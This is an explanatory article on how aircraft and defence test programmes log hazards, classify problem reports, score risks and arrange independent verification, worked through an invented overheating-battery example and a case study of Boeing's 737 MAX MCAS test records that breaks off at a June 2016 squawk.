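# How Test Programmes Record and Judge Safety-Relevant Observations: Hazard Logs and Independent Verification

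## From a test observation to a safety decision

Companies test aircraft, drugs, road vehicles and AI models before releasing them, partly to find out how they could cause harm. Testers often see things nobody expected, such as a strange reading, a patient who faints, or a program that does something nobody asked for. A test observation is anything a tester notices or an instrument records during a test, before anyone has decided what it means. Some observations point to a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not it already has. Someone has to write the observation down, decide whether it matters for safety, and tell the people who can change the product.

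Engineers keep two main records for this work. A problem report, which test pilots call a squawk, covers one fault or oddity and stays open until someone resolves it. A hazard log lists a whole system's hazards, with the assessed risk, the measures taken and the current status of each. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for defence projects, requires the log to show what people decided about each hazard, when and why.

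The maker of a product usually runs most of the tests and is the first to judge the results. Regulators and customers commonly guard against error and self-interest by requiring hazard logs and reports, and by asking for independent verification, which means checking by people who did not build the system and whose pay and reporting line do not depend on the result.

### One overheating battery

In an invented example, a company is testing a battery pack for a small aircraft. Forty minutes into a discharge test, one cell climbs to 71 °C, above its limit of 60 °C, stays there for ninety seconds and then cools. The pack still delivers its full rated energy, which is what the test was meant to measure.

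A technician sees the spike on her screen. Her form has a box for "pass" and a box for "fail", and the pack has passed. If she ticks the box and moves on, the observation is lost at the first step because it is never recorded. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) treats testing and evaluation as separate duties partly for this reason. Testers collect data, including signs of previously unidentified hazards, and evaluators then decide how safe the system is. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise wants the hazard log updated when a "relevant incident" occurs during testing, but the technician must still make a small safety judgement about what is relevant before she writes anything.

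Suppose she does write "cell 14 warm, recovered" in the test diary. Someone then has to classify the entry. EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)*, guidance from the European aviation regulator, has four states for a problem report: recorded, classified, resolved and closed. A report counts as "significant" if the problem has an actual or potential effect that may lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition. The word "potential" matters here because the battery did no damage on the test bench but might do so in flight. If an engineer files the entry under "instrumentation", the observation is *recorded without a safety label*, and people who later search for safety problems will not find it.

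*Apollo Experience Report* (Adams, 1974) describes how NASA's early reporting system for the Apollo programme covered only "failures", meaning parts that did not perform their function. A dented tank still worked, so contractors classed it as an "unsatisfactory condition". They dealt with such conditions internally and did not report them to NASA, even when they were significant. NASA later widened the system to cover both kinds and replaced "failure" with "problem" in its name. Ranking every hazard high would not solve this. The Air Force Safety Agency warns that a hazard ranked too low gets too little attention and may end in an accident, while one ranked too high distorts the process and makes the whole system less credible.

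The battery entry, now with a safety label, needs a disposition, which is the recorded decision to fix, investigate, accept or close it. An engineer suspects a loose temperature sensor. He replaces it, repeats the test, sees no spike and closes the entry. Nobody has examined the old sensor, so the entry is *closed on an untested assumption*. The repeat test supports his explanation less than it seems to. If the cell itself overheats in one run out of fifty, a single repeat will look normal 98 percent of the time. The team would need about 150 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the spike again.

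The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* describes a partial defence that the laboratory used on NASA spacecraft such as the Mariner probes. Engineers give each report two scores. The first, from 1 to 3, rates how bad the failure would have been in flight, ignoring any backup equipment. The second, from 1 to 4, rates how well they understand the cause and how far they trust the fix. A report that scores 2 or 3 on the first scale and 3 or 4 on the second is a "Red Flag", and the project manager must sign its closure and give a written reason for accepting the remaining risk. Fewer than 5 percent of reports are Red Flags, so managers can read them. The battery report would score 4 on the second scale, because the cause is unknown and the fix uncertain, and would very probably be a Red Flag.

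The observation would not be flagged if the engineer felt sure that his sensor was at fault. The second score depends on the engineer's confidence, so an overconfident engineer can rate the cause as known and the fix as certain. The laboratory also rates faults in test equipment as negligible in effect. It requires the hardware to pass the test it failed, but an intermittent fault can easily go undetected in the retest.

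On Apollo, NASA also distinguished between "closed" and "explained" problems. A problem was "closed" when NASA agreed with the contractor's account of the cause and with the corrective action. It was "explained" when NASA agreed that no corrective action was necessary, because the mission could go ahead without harm even if the problem came back. An "explained" entry kept the accepted risk visible to the board that cleared each flight. Similarly, the UK Ministry of Defence says projects should never delete a hazard from the log, only close it and give the justification.

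Finally, the battery team may trace the heat to a badly placed cell and move the cell, but the finding is *not passed on* to a drone maker that the company also supplies with the old pack. According to Adams, NASA and its contractors lost some reported failures on Apollo because no central office collected them. NASA then set up central assessment areas and required contractors to report serious problems within 24 hours. To check what suppliers told the main contractors, it also asked government inspectors at suppliers' plants to report significant problems directly, although some inspectors responded poorly. When a hazard belongs to another project, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the team to inform the responsible person there and to note in its own log that it has done so.

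### Judging at the time and judging later

People may judge the safety significance of a temperature spike during the week of the test or two years later. *Judgement at the time* is a decision about safety significance made while the test programme can still act on it. *Later judgement* is one made in a subsequent review, often after an accident or an outside disclosure.

Judging an observation when it is made is valuable mainly because the design can still change. Moving a cell costs little while the pack exists mainly as drawings. The Air Force Safety Agency notes that once customers have the product, a redesign is expensive and slow, and the hazard remains until the last unit has been refitted. Managers therefore tend to change procedures or training first, which can make an accident less likely but doesn't remove the hazard.

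Engineers who judge at the time, however, have one temperature trace and a delivery date. When a risk is still above the acceptable level just before a test, according to the handbook, "the initial attitude will be to accept the risk and proceed with the test". The alternatives are to limit the test, change it, or stop until someone redesigns the system. The volume of problems adds to the pressure. Apollo hardware produced more than 50,000 in all, and about 1,800 a month at the peak in late 1966. In the early years contractors had to close each failure within 30 to 45 days. Adams counts it as an achievement that they closed so many so quickly, and it was a feat of organisation, but we can't tell from the number of closures how many were careful and how many were hasty.

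People who review a decision after an accident have more information than the team that made it. After a fire, investigators can cut open the burnt pack, inspect others from the same batch and compare service records. They also know the outcome, which may include deaths. Knowing it makes ninety seconds of heat look like an obvious warning, but to the engineer it was one odd trace among dozens, most of which meant nothing. Reviewers also spend most of their time on decisions that ended badly, and seldom look at similar risks that other teams accepted without any harm. A later verdict that "they should have known" therefore needs support from the evidence the team had at the time.

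There are good reasons to record the grounds for a decision as well as its result. The Air Force Safety Agency tells managers to record the factors behind any decision to accept a risk, because a later accident will probably lead to a review of that decision. It adds that some risk analyses will be wrong, and that nobody can correct them without a record to compare with events.

### Why makers test their own products

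Leaving most tests to the manufacturer is practical because its engineers know the design and can tell a normal reading from a strange one. The manufacturer also owns the prototypes, test benches and data, often long before an outsider could buy the product. An outside team would have to learn the system first, and someone would have to pay for that.

Aviation regulators let company staff carry out some of the official checks. In the United States, *Title 14 Part 183* authorises the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to designate private persons to examine, inspect and test on its behalf. According to FAA guidance for the public, these designees can be company employees, outside consultants or whole organisations. The FAA remains responsible for overseeing them. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) recounts that the agency's predecessor began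 to appoint individual designees in the 1940s and added organisations in the 1950s, to stretch its limited resources and to use the experience inside manufacturers. The 2005 rule created the present scheme for organisations, known as Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

The FAA delegates much of its certification work. In October 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Safety* that designees performed 90 percent of the FAA's certification activities. This freed FAA staff for the most safety-critical work, such as new and complex designs, and saved companies time and money. The auditors' main criticism was that the FAA oversaw designees inconsistently. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2015), the US transport department's internal auditor, found that one manufacturer had approved about 90 percent of the design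 decisions for its own aircraft. According to the audit summary in *Audit Reports*, the FAA also had no comprehensive process for working out how many staff it needed to oversee such companies.

Some FAA employees thought the agency was giving up too much oversight. In their *Aircraft Certification “Transformation” Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (2017), PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, three unions of certification staff, objected to a plan to cut the share of resources devoted to direct certification work from about 40 percent to 15 percent. Unions have jobs to protect, so their objection is weak evidence of danger by itself, but it shows that the dispute about oversight was documented before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

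### Three senses of independence

A checker may be "independent" in only one of several senses. The usual definitions come from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation (checking that a product matches its specification and does what its users need). The wording here follows the edition for software (IEEE, 2005). A later revision also covers systems and hardware (IEEE, 2025).

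Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools, such as their own thermometers for the battery, or first test any shared tools for errors that could hide faults.

Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to an organisation separate from the developers and the programme's managers. They decide what to examine, and how and when to examine it. They report to the developers and managers at the same time, without needing anyone's approval first.

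Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so the developers cannot spend it on their own problems when the project is late.

IEEE grades five common arrangements on these three scales:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
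| Modified | An outside team that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not the builders | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, inside the development process | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

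IEEE objects to internal checking because colleagues tend to share the assumptions that hid the error. An internal checker, for example, has probably also heard about the loose sensor. By the same standard, an FAA designee on a manufacturer's payroll may be technically independent of the design team but is not financially independent of the company.

IEEE gives the modified arrangement its top grade for financial independence because the checkers have a separate budget. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a review of Space Shuttle software, is stricter because developers and checkers take both direction and money from one organisation. The review also found that the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director rather than the Shuttle programme, but received part of its money for this work from the programme.

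Air Force representatives told the review committee that outside checkers had found errors everyone else would have missed, but that the further a team was from the developers, the longer its findings took to reach them. The claim about missed errors is the agency's account of its own experience, without a controlled comparison. The delay matters a good deal for judgements made at the time, because a finding that arrives after the design is frozen is much less useful.

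### What different kinds of evidence can show

Written rules set out what testers should record, but they are weak evidence of what testers actually record. Accident inquiries can reconstruct a single decision in great detail, but they mostly cover programmes that ended in harm. Experiments on near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) can isolate what influences a judgement, though participants don't face the pressure of delivering a real aircraft. Researchers who compare full records with published reports can count what was left out, but often don't learn why. Parallel measurement can check a manufacturer's figures only for the quantity measured. Figures from mandatory reporting are hard to interpret because a rise can mean more hazards or more candid reporting. Accounts of incidents in AI evaluations are recent and detailed, but much of the underlying record belongs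 to the companies whose models were involved.

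## What a hazard log contains and how entries are classified

ASEMS, the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, defines a hazard log as the "continually updated record of the Hazards, accident sequences and accidents associated with a ...", including information on how the project manages each risk. The definition comes from Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry's safety standard for military equipment. An accident sequence is the chain of events between a hazard and the harm, for example a hot cell that heats its neighbours until the pack catches fire. The log covers accidents that could conceivably happen as well as those that have, so a project can fill in much of it before testing starts.

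The Ministry suggests dividing the log into five parts. The first describes the system and sets out the scales for severity and probability. Two more list the possible accidents and the hazards that could cause them, with cross-references because one hazard can lead to several accidents and one accident can have several causes. The fourth is a short statement of the whole system's current risk class, and the fifth is a journal that records when the log began and every entry since. Each agreed safety measure has an owner, such as the main contractor for a design change. Only one administrator can change the log, though other staff can read it. ASEMS's *Hazard Log*, a shorter guide in the same manual, recommends keeping a hazard "open" until the team has confirmed that every measure is finished. For example, a plan to write an emergency procedure for a hot battery would not be enough to close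 the entry.

### The American minimum

American military rules list the required fields one by one. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the log goes by the name "hazard tracking system" and must hold at least eight kinds of information. For the overheating cell in the invented battery test, an early entry might look like this:

| Required field | Possible entry |
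|---|---|
| Identified hazard | Cell 14 overheats during discharge |
| Associated mishap | Fire in the pack during flight |
| Risk assessments | Initial 1C (High); target 1E (Medium); next bench test 3C (Medium) |
| Measures identified | Move the cell; add an automatic cut-out; add a cockpit warning |
| Measures selected | Move the cell; add an automatic cut-out |
| Hazard status | Open |
| Verification of risk reduction | None yet; 150 discharge runs planned |
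| Risk acceptances | Next bench test only, signed by the programme manager |

Each risk code combines a severity number with a probability letter. The initial risk stays in the log as a fixed baseline, so a later reader can see how far the team claims to have lowered the risk. The target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach. The last code, the "event risk", applies to a single test or demonstration of a particular configuration. It is lower here because nobody sits near the pack during a bench test.

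The eight fields leave out the cause of the hazard, the person responsible for the next step and the history of changes to the entry. The Department has longer lists that include all three, but they apply only when a contract requires them. Without a change history, an engineer could reword the hazard in March and a reader in June would see only the new wording.

The standard is still in use. Its current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), includes a first set of changes, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) cites the standard in its safety rules for a test centre.

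Both the contractor and the government must have access to the log. The government also receives "government purpose rights", which let officials use and share the data for public purposes but not commercial ones. These rights also cover the studies, test data and notes that the contractor produces in connection with the log. An official who doubts the entry on cell 14 therefore has a contractual basis for asking to see the temperature trace. That basis is weaker for a trace that nobody connected with a hazard.

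### Scoring a hazard and accepting the risk

The Department of Defense sorts the possible result of each hazard into four severity categories, by injury, environmental damage or cost. A result is Catastrophic if it involves at least one death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal covers injuries that lead to at least one lost working day, or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything less is Negligible.

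Probability has five ordinary levels. Teams should use representative data on frequency where they have them, and otherwise choose the description that fits best. The two scales together give the risk level:

| Chance of the mishap in one item's life | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
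| B. Probable: several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional: likely at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E. Improbable: can be assumed not to happen | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is only for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to this level. The Department wants teams to remove a hazard by design if they can. If they can't, they should try, in order, a design change that reduces the risk, a protective device such as the automatic cut-out, a warning device, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, the Department advises against relying on that last group alone.

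In the battery example, the worst credible result is a fire in flight that kills someone, so the hazard belongs in the first column. The team guesses that a fire is likely at some point in a pack's life, which makes the code 1C and the risk High. An optimistic engineer might argue that the pilot would always land in time and at worst lose a few days' work to a minor injury. That would change the code to 3C and the risk to Medium, even though the temperature trace is the same.

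Before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, an official must accept the risk, and the risk level determines which official. Under a Department of Defense (2020) instruction on engineering, only the acquisition chief of the service concerned or of the whole department could accept High risks. Serious risks required acceptance at the level of the programme executive officer, who ranks above the programme manager, and the programme manager could accept Medium and Low risks. A user representative also had to formally agree to High and Serious risks. For a test, this person comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed.

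These rules give a programme manager, who also answers for cost and schedule, a reason to prefer the lower score. If a Catastrophic hazard moves from Remote to Improbable, its risk falls from Serious to Medium, and the manager can accept it without a superior's signature or the users' consent. Managers don't necessarily understate their scores, but a reviewer should look most closely at the evidence for entries that fall just below a boundary.

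Software has a separate scheme. The standard describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, and past data can't supply it. Teams instead combine the severity category with the degree of control the software has over the hardware. If a program can disconnect the aircraft's only battery and nobody has time to intervene, the team must analyse the program's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. If any of this work is missing, the team must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The programme manager then has to pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk. A hardware team without data, by contrast, can choose the description it thinks fits.

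### How little one event fixes

Seeing an event once in testing gives very little information about how often it happens. Suppose the team has run its packs for 400 hours in total and one cell has overheated. The obvious estimate of the rate is 1/400, or 0.0025 per hour. If such events happen independently and at a constant rate, the number seen in 400 hours follows a Poisson distribution whose only unknown is the expected number, μ. The exact 95 percent interval excludes rates so low that the chance of seeing one or more events would be under 2.5 percent, and rates so high that the chance of seeing one or none would be under 2.5 percent.

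At the upper limit, the chance of seeing no more than one event is 2.5 percent:

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 5.57, and the rate is 5.57/400 ≈ 0.014 per hour.

At the lower limit, the chance of seeing at least one event is 2.5 percent:

1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 0.025, and the rate is 0.025/400 ≈ 0.00006 per hour.

The cell might therefore overheat as often as once in about 70 hours or as rarely as once in about 16,000, so the upper limit on the rate is some 220 times the lower. If a pack lasts 1,000 hours in service, the upper limit means 14 overheated cells in its life, while the lower limit means a 6 percent chance of one. On the matrix, the upper limit falls under Frequent and the lower under Remote.

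To use the matrix, the team must also estimate the probability of the mishap, which here is a fire. It needs to know what share of overheated cells set the pack alight, and it has seen one overheated cell and no fire. The rule of three is a shortcut for results like this, where the event has not occurred. If an event has a chance p of happening in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n trials without the event, a rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible at 95 percent confidence.

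If all 150 planned discharge runs are clean, that limit is one in fifty. The shortcut fails for very small numbers of runs, but the exact formula still works. With one clean run, such as the engineer's retest, it rules out only rates above 95 percent. Similarly, if one cell overheats without a fire, the share of overheated cells that burn could still be anywhere up to 95 percent. The team could narrow this range by overheating cells on purpose behind a blast screen. If thirty cells overheated without a fire, the plausible share would fall below about 10 percent.

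Both calculations assume that the trials are alike. If the engineers moved the cell halfway through the 400 hours, they would have two designs with less evidence on each. Hours on a cool test bench are also weak evidence of performance on a hot runway.

### Severity classes in civil aviation

Civil aviation regulators allow much lower rates than a test programme could measure. For the systems of large aeroplanes, the customary limits under the certification rule known as 25.1309 are as follows:

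| Severity class | Typical effect | Average probability allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000, for reference only |
| Major | Much smaller margins or much more work for the crew; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
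| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

These words have different meanings on the military scale. The death of a single passenger makes a hazard Catastrophic for the US military but may make it only Hazardous in civil aviation.

By the rule of three, showing a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. If two units each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. If one failure in a hundred comes from something that disables both units, such as heat from the battery, the chance rises about a thousandfold, to one in ten million. A single test in which both units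 fail together would cast serious doubt on the one-in-ten-billion figure, which no feasible number of flights can confirm.

### Problems still open at certification

A new aircraft usually has some known faults when the regulator approves it. A problem report is open if it has not reached the "closed" state by then. The FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), or advisory circular AC 20-189, covers such reports for electronic systems, including their software. The FAA asks the applicant to put each report into one of at least four classes, and EASA (2022) asks for the same minimum in its European counterpart.

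- *Significant*: the problem may lead to a failure condition rated Major or worse, or may affect compliance with the operating rules.
- *Functional*: the problem affects, or could affect, how the equipment, system or aircraft works.
- *Process*: someone departed from the development process, but this cannot affect safety or function.
- *Life Cycle Data*: a development record, such as a requirements document, is deficient, but the process itself is not at fault.

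If more than one class fits, the applicant must use the highest. The applicant must also look for the technical cause of every Significant or Functional problem and justify any claim that a problem in a lower class cannot affect safety or function.

Suppose the electronic monitor in the battery pack sometimes fails to report a hot cell. Its supplier may not know whether the aircraft has a second temperature sensor, so the fault could be Functional or Significant, depending on the installation. The FAA tells the supplier to choose Significant. The aircraft maker, which knows there is a second sensor, may then classify the same report as Functional if it documents the reason. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's first score, by contrast, rates a failure as if there were no backup. The FAA's method gives a more realistic picture of the aircraft, provided the backup works as the applicant expects.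 Sometimes the expected backup is the pilot, as it was when Boeing classified a failure of MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX.

The applicant has to resolve a Significant problem before approval only if there is no sufficient mitigation or justification for accepting its effect on safety. A system can therefore enter service with a serious fault and a written argument for accepting it, and the quality of that argument matters more than the fault's classification.

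The applicant gives the affected companies a summary of the open reports, including the conditions under which each problem occurs and any limits on how crews may use the equipment. The regulator receives this summary on request. Makers of separately approved equipment may leave out reports in the two lower classes if installers don't need them, but must show them to the regulator if it asks. American defence officials, by contrast, have standing access to the contractor's hazard log. The circular is voluntary, since an applicant can propose another way of meeting the regulations. Its companion, the FAA's *Best Practices for Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), isn't legally binding either.

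### Two records of the same hazard

Engineers build a hazard log mainly by reasoning about what could go wrong. They examine the design part by part, study accidents with similar systems and work out what would happen if any part failed or anyone made a mistake. Problem reports record what people have observed or instruments have measured. The log may therefore list a possible battery fire that has never happened, while the problem reports may describe a warm cell that nobody has yet connected with a fire.

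Testers can use the log to decide which odd readings deserve attention, and analysts can use problem reports to find hazards they missed or scored too low. Suppose the analysts had logged overheating at once in a million hours. At that rate, the chance of seeing an overheated cell in 400 hours is about 1 in 2,500. One such event would be strong evidence against the logged rate, though too little to establish the true rate.

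Someone has to transfer the information between the two records for this to happen. The eight American minimum fields do not include a reference to the problem report or test observation behind a hazard. A contract may include a review of deficiency reports and mishaps as an extra task. The UK Ministry of Defence wants projects to attach or cross-reference failure and incident reports, but only where the log has adequate capacity and resources permit. A project can therefore keep both records as the rules require and still not notice that an entry in one is relevant to an entry in the other.

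American defence programmes must also keep a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, usually shortened to FRACAS. Staff report a failure, find its cause, change the design or the process, and check that the change worked. Engineers call this a closed loop because the evidence from the check goes back to the original report, which stays open until then. A careful FRACAS team would have examined the suspect temperature sensor before closing the battery report. If the sensor had been sound, the team would have gone back to the cell.

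The Department of Defense's 2020 instruction required programmes to maintain a FRACAS from design through testing to service, but it placed this requirement under reliability and maintainability and dealt with hazards separately under system safety. Reliability engineers mostly want to know how often equipment stops doing its job, and the same part of the instruction calls for agreed definitions of failure. A battery pack that overheats briefly but delivers its full energy may not meet the definition. The overheating could then go unrecorded in both the FRACAS and the hazard log, much as NASA's first failure reports omitted the dented tanks on Apollo.

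### True, complete and read

Written rules can't show that an entry is true. The UK Ministry of Defence asks projects to make "every effort" to keep their records accurate, attributable, up to date and complete, and points out that the log could come up in legal proceedings. That prospect may encourage care, but it may also encourage cautious wording. An inspector can easily check that all eight American fields are filled in, but the battery entry would pass that check with the words "sensor replaced, retest passed, risk Medium" even if the sensor had never been faulty.

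The rules also cannot show that anyone reads the log. The Ministry gives project staff read-only access, opens the log to auditors and regulators, and expects a safety committee to review outstanding issues regularly. But a committee can still go through several hundred entries in an afternoon without discussing any of them properly. ASEMS warns that a poorly structured log can obscure hazards, and that badly defined entries are hard to reorganise later because the log must keep a clear trail of changes. Evidence on how people use hazard logs has to come from practice, such as the log for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft and the experience of hospitals working under the NHS's clinical-safety standards.

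Completeness is the hardest of the three to check, because nothing in the log shows that an observation was left out. An auditor who suspects that a hot cell is missing from the log has to find the spikes in the temperature traces and check which ones were entered.

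## Boeing's test records on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing's staff had recorded a pilot reacting dangerously slowly to such a failure in 2012, and a test pilot struggling against MCAS in 2016.

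The fullest account of these records is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it from about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. They argue a case against Boeing and the FAA, at times in heated language, so their findings need comparing with those of less partisan bodies. Two such bodies reported in 2019: the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

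The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to lift the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is already high. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) came on when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor reported too high an angle. It then turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse this with their trim switches, which also move the stabiliser. If the reported angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS turned the stabiliser again. MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight, so one faulty sensor could start this cycle and keep it going. The standard remedy was to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor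 and adjust it by hand.

### Ten seconds in a simulator

In late 2012 Boeing's test pilots practised responding to a runaway stabiliser in a flight simulator during a wind-up turn, a turn that the pilot steadily tightens. An engineer described the results in an email on 1 November. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognised the problem and responded in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cut-out switch and found the result catastrophic. According to Boeing's later records, this was because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from flying too fast after such a delay.

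The engineer saw that Boeing could either rely on training and knowledge of MCAS to produce a quick response and design for a hazardous failure, or assume that some pilots would respond too slowly and design for a catastrophic one.

Between July 2015 and June 2018, Boeing issued six versions of an internal "coordination sheet" on MCAS that mentioned the ten-second result, four of them before the FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Each version called the slow response catastrophic but rated the failure Hazardous, because Boeing counted on pilots to recognise it from their training and to work as a team.

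The sheets also gave four seconds as a typical reaction time, but the email describes only two pilots, one quick and one slow. If nobody else took part, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share of slow pilots runs from about 1 to 99 percent. Test pilots in a simulator probably also expect something to go wrong, unlike most airline crews.

Boeing took the four-second figure from FAA guidance, which presumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and deal with it in that time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concludes that the guidance on recognition and reaction times needs updating. In a passage that the House committee quotes, the panel adds that it found no studies to support the guidance, and that pilots in real accidents may take much longer.

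Boeing's authorised representatives were employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. At least four of them prepared, reviewed, approved or received the coordination sheets. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the ten-second result, and Boeing could not find a record of sending the agency any of the sheets, though someone may have mentioned the result in conversation. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he first heard of the result while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020, and the programme's general manager had not known of it either.

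### From Hazardous to Catastrophic

Boeing judged the same failure in a wind-up turn to be Hazardous if the pilot responded after about four seconds and Catastrophic if the response took more than ten. The NTSB reports that Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight, up to the system's full limit, as Major, a lower class. Boeing reasoned that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the change of flight path or the heavier controls, and would then follow the usual procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

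To see what the customary limits for these three classes would have meant for MCAS, suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate invented for this example.

| Situation | Boeing's judgement | Customary limit per flight hour | What the limit would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight, prompt response | Major | 1 in 100,000 | One sensor is just good enough |
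| Wind-up turn, about 4 seconds | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | The failure must be 100 times rarer |
| Wind-up turn, more than 10 seconds | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | The failure must be 10,000 times rarer, and no single fault may cause it |

A designer can also allow for how seldom airliners make wind-up turns. If they spent a thousandth of their flying time in these turns, the sensor would fail during a turn about once in 100 million hours. That would be rare enough for a Hazardous failure but ten times too frequent for a Catastrophic one. Even a much more reliable sensor would not have satisfied the rule on single faults. The House committee quotes this rule from FAA guidance for small aeroplanes, but a similar fail-safe principle applies to airliners.

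A Catastrophic rating would have pushed Boeing towards using two sensors and disabling MCAS whenever they disagreed. The company was well able to do this. On the KC-46, a tanker it built for the US Air Force, MCAS used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

The table has no row for a slow response in normal flight, although both accidents happened in normal flight. According to the coordination sheets, wind-up turns were the only manoeuvres in which Boeing let the stabiliser run until the pilot reacted. Before relying on the Major rating, Boeing needed to find out whether a slow response during an ordinary climb would be easier or harder to survive than one in a wind-up turn.

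In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA assumed that one pilot in a hundred would fail to react properly to a false activation of MCAS. It estimated that without a redesign, and despite new instructions to pilots, there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, a round figure for illustration, that would be about one crash in 29 million hours, some 35 times the limit for a Catastrophic failure. It would also imply roughly one false activation in 290,000 hours, well within the limit for a Major failure. On these figures, whether the system passed would have depended on how its assessors treated the one pilot in a hundred who failed to react properly.

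The House committee considers the FAA's assumption far too generous, because one of Boeing's test pilots had been too slow in the simulator. If only one pilot in a hundred were that slow, as the FAA assumed, a test with two pilots would include a slow one about 2 percent of the time. The result is therefore evidence against the FAA's figure, though only two pilots took part and they were flying an unusual manoeuvre.

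### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres outside normal airline flying, and limited it to moving the stabiliser 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March the programme's leaders approved a version of MCAS that worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

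About three hours later, the 737's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS operated only far outside normal conditions. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew.

Boeing did not keep its hazard documents up to date as the aircraft changed. It told the FAA in December 2018 that its table of hazards still contained the earlier limits on MCAS. Boeing had also analysed single and multiple failures before the redesign and had not repeated the analysis. The JATR likewise found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments or adequately reviewed the assumptions behind them.

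The NTSB, however, reports that pilots tried the more powerful MCAS in a motion simulator after the redesign, and that Boeing concluded the hazard classification should stay the same. Boeing therefore did reconsider the severity of the failure, even though it did not update the old limits in the table.

The simulator tests were weak because they left out the warnings that a faulty sensor would trigger in a real aircraft. Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser directly, without feeding MCAS a false sensor reading, so the pilots only saw the trim wheel turn and felt the controls grow heavy. A real sensor fault would also have set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. Correcting the table to 2.5 degrees would have given the FAA the new limit, but would not have shown how crews responded to several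 alarms at once.

### The squawk of June 2016

On 13 June 2016 a Boeing test pilot was flying the MAX at low speed when MCAS worked against his attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer who examined the flight data described the motion as "ratchiness" and recommended a squawk. One of the test pilots then entered the problem in Boeing's reporting system.

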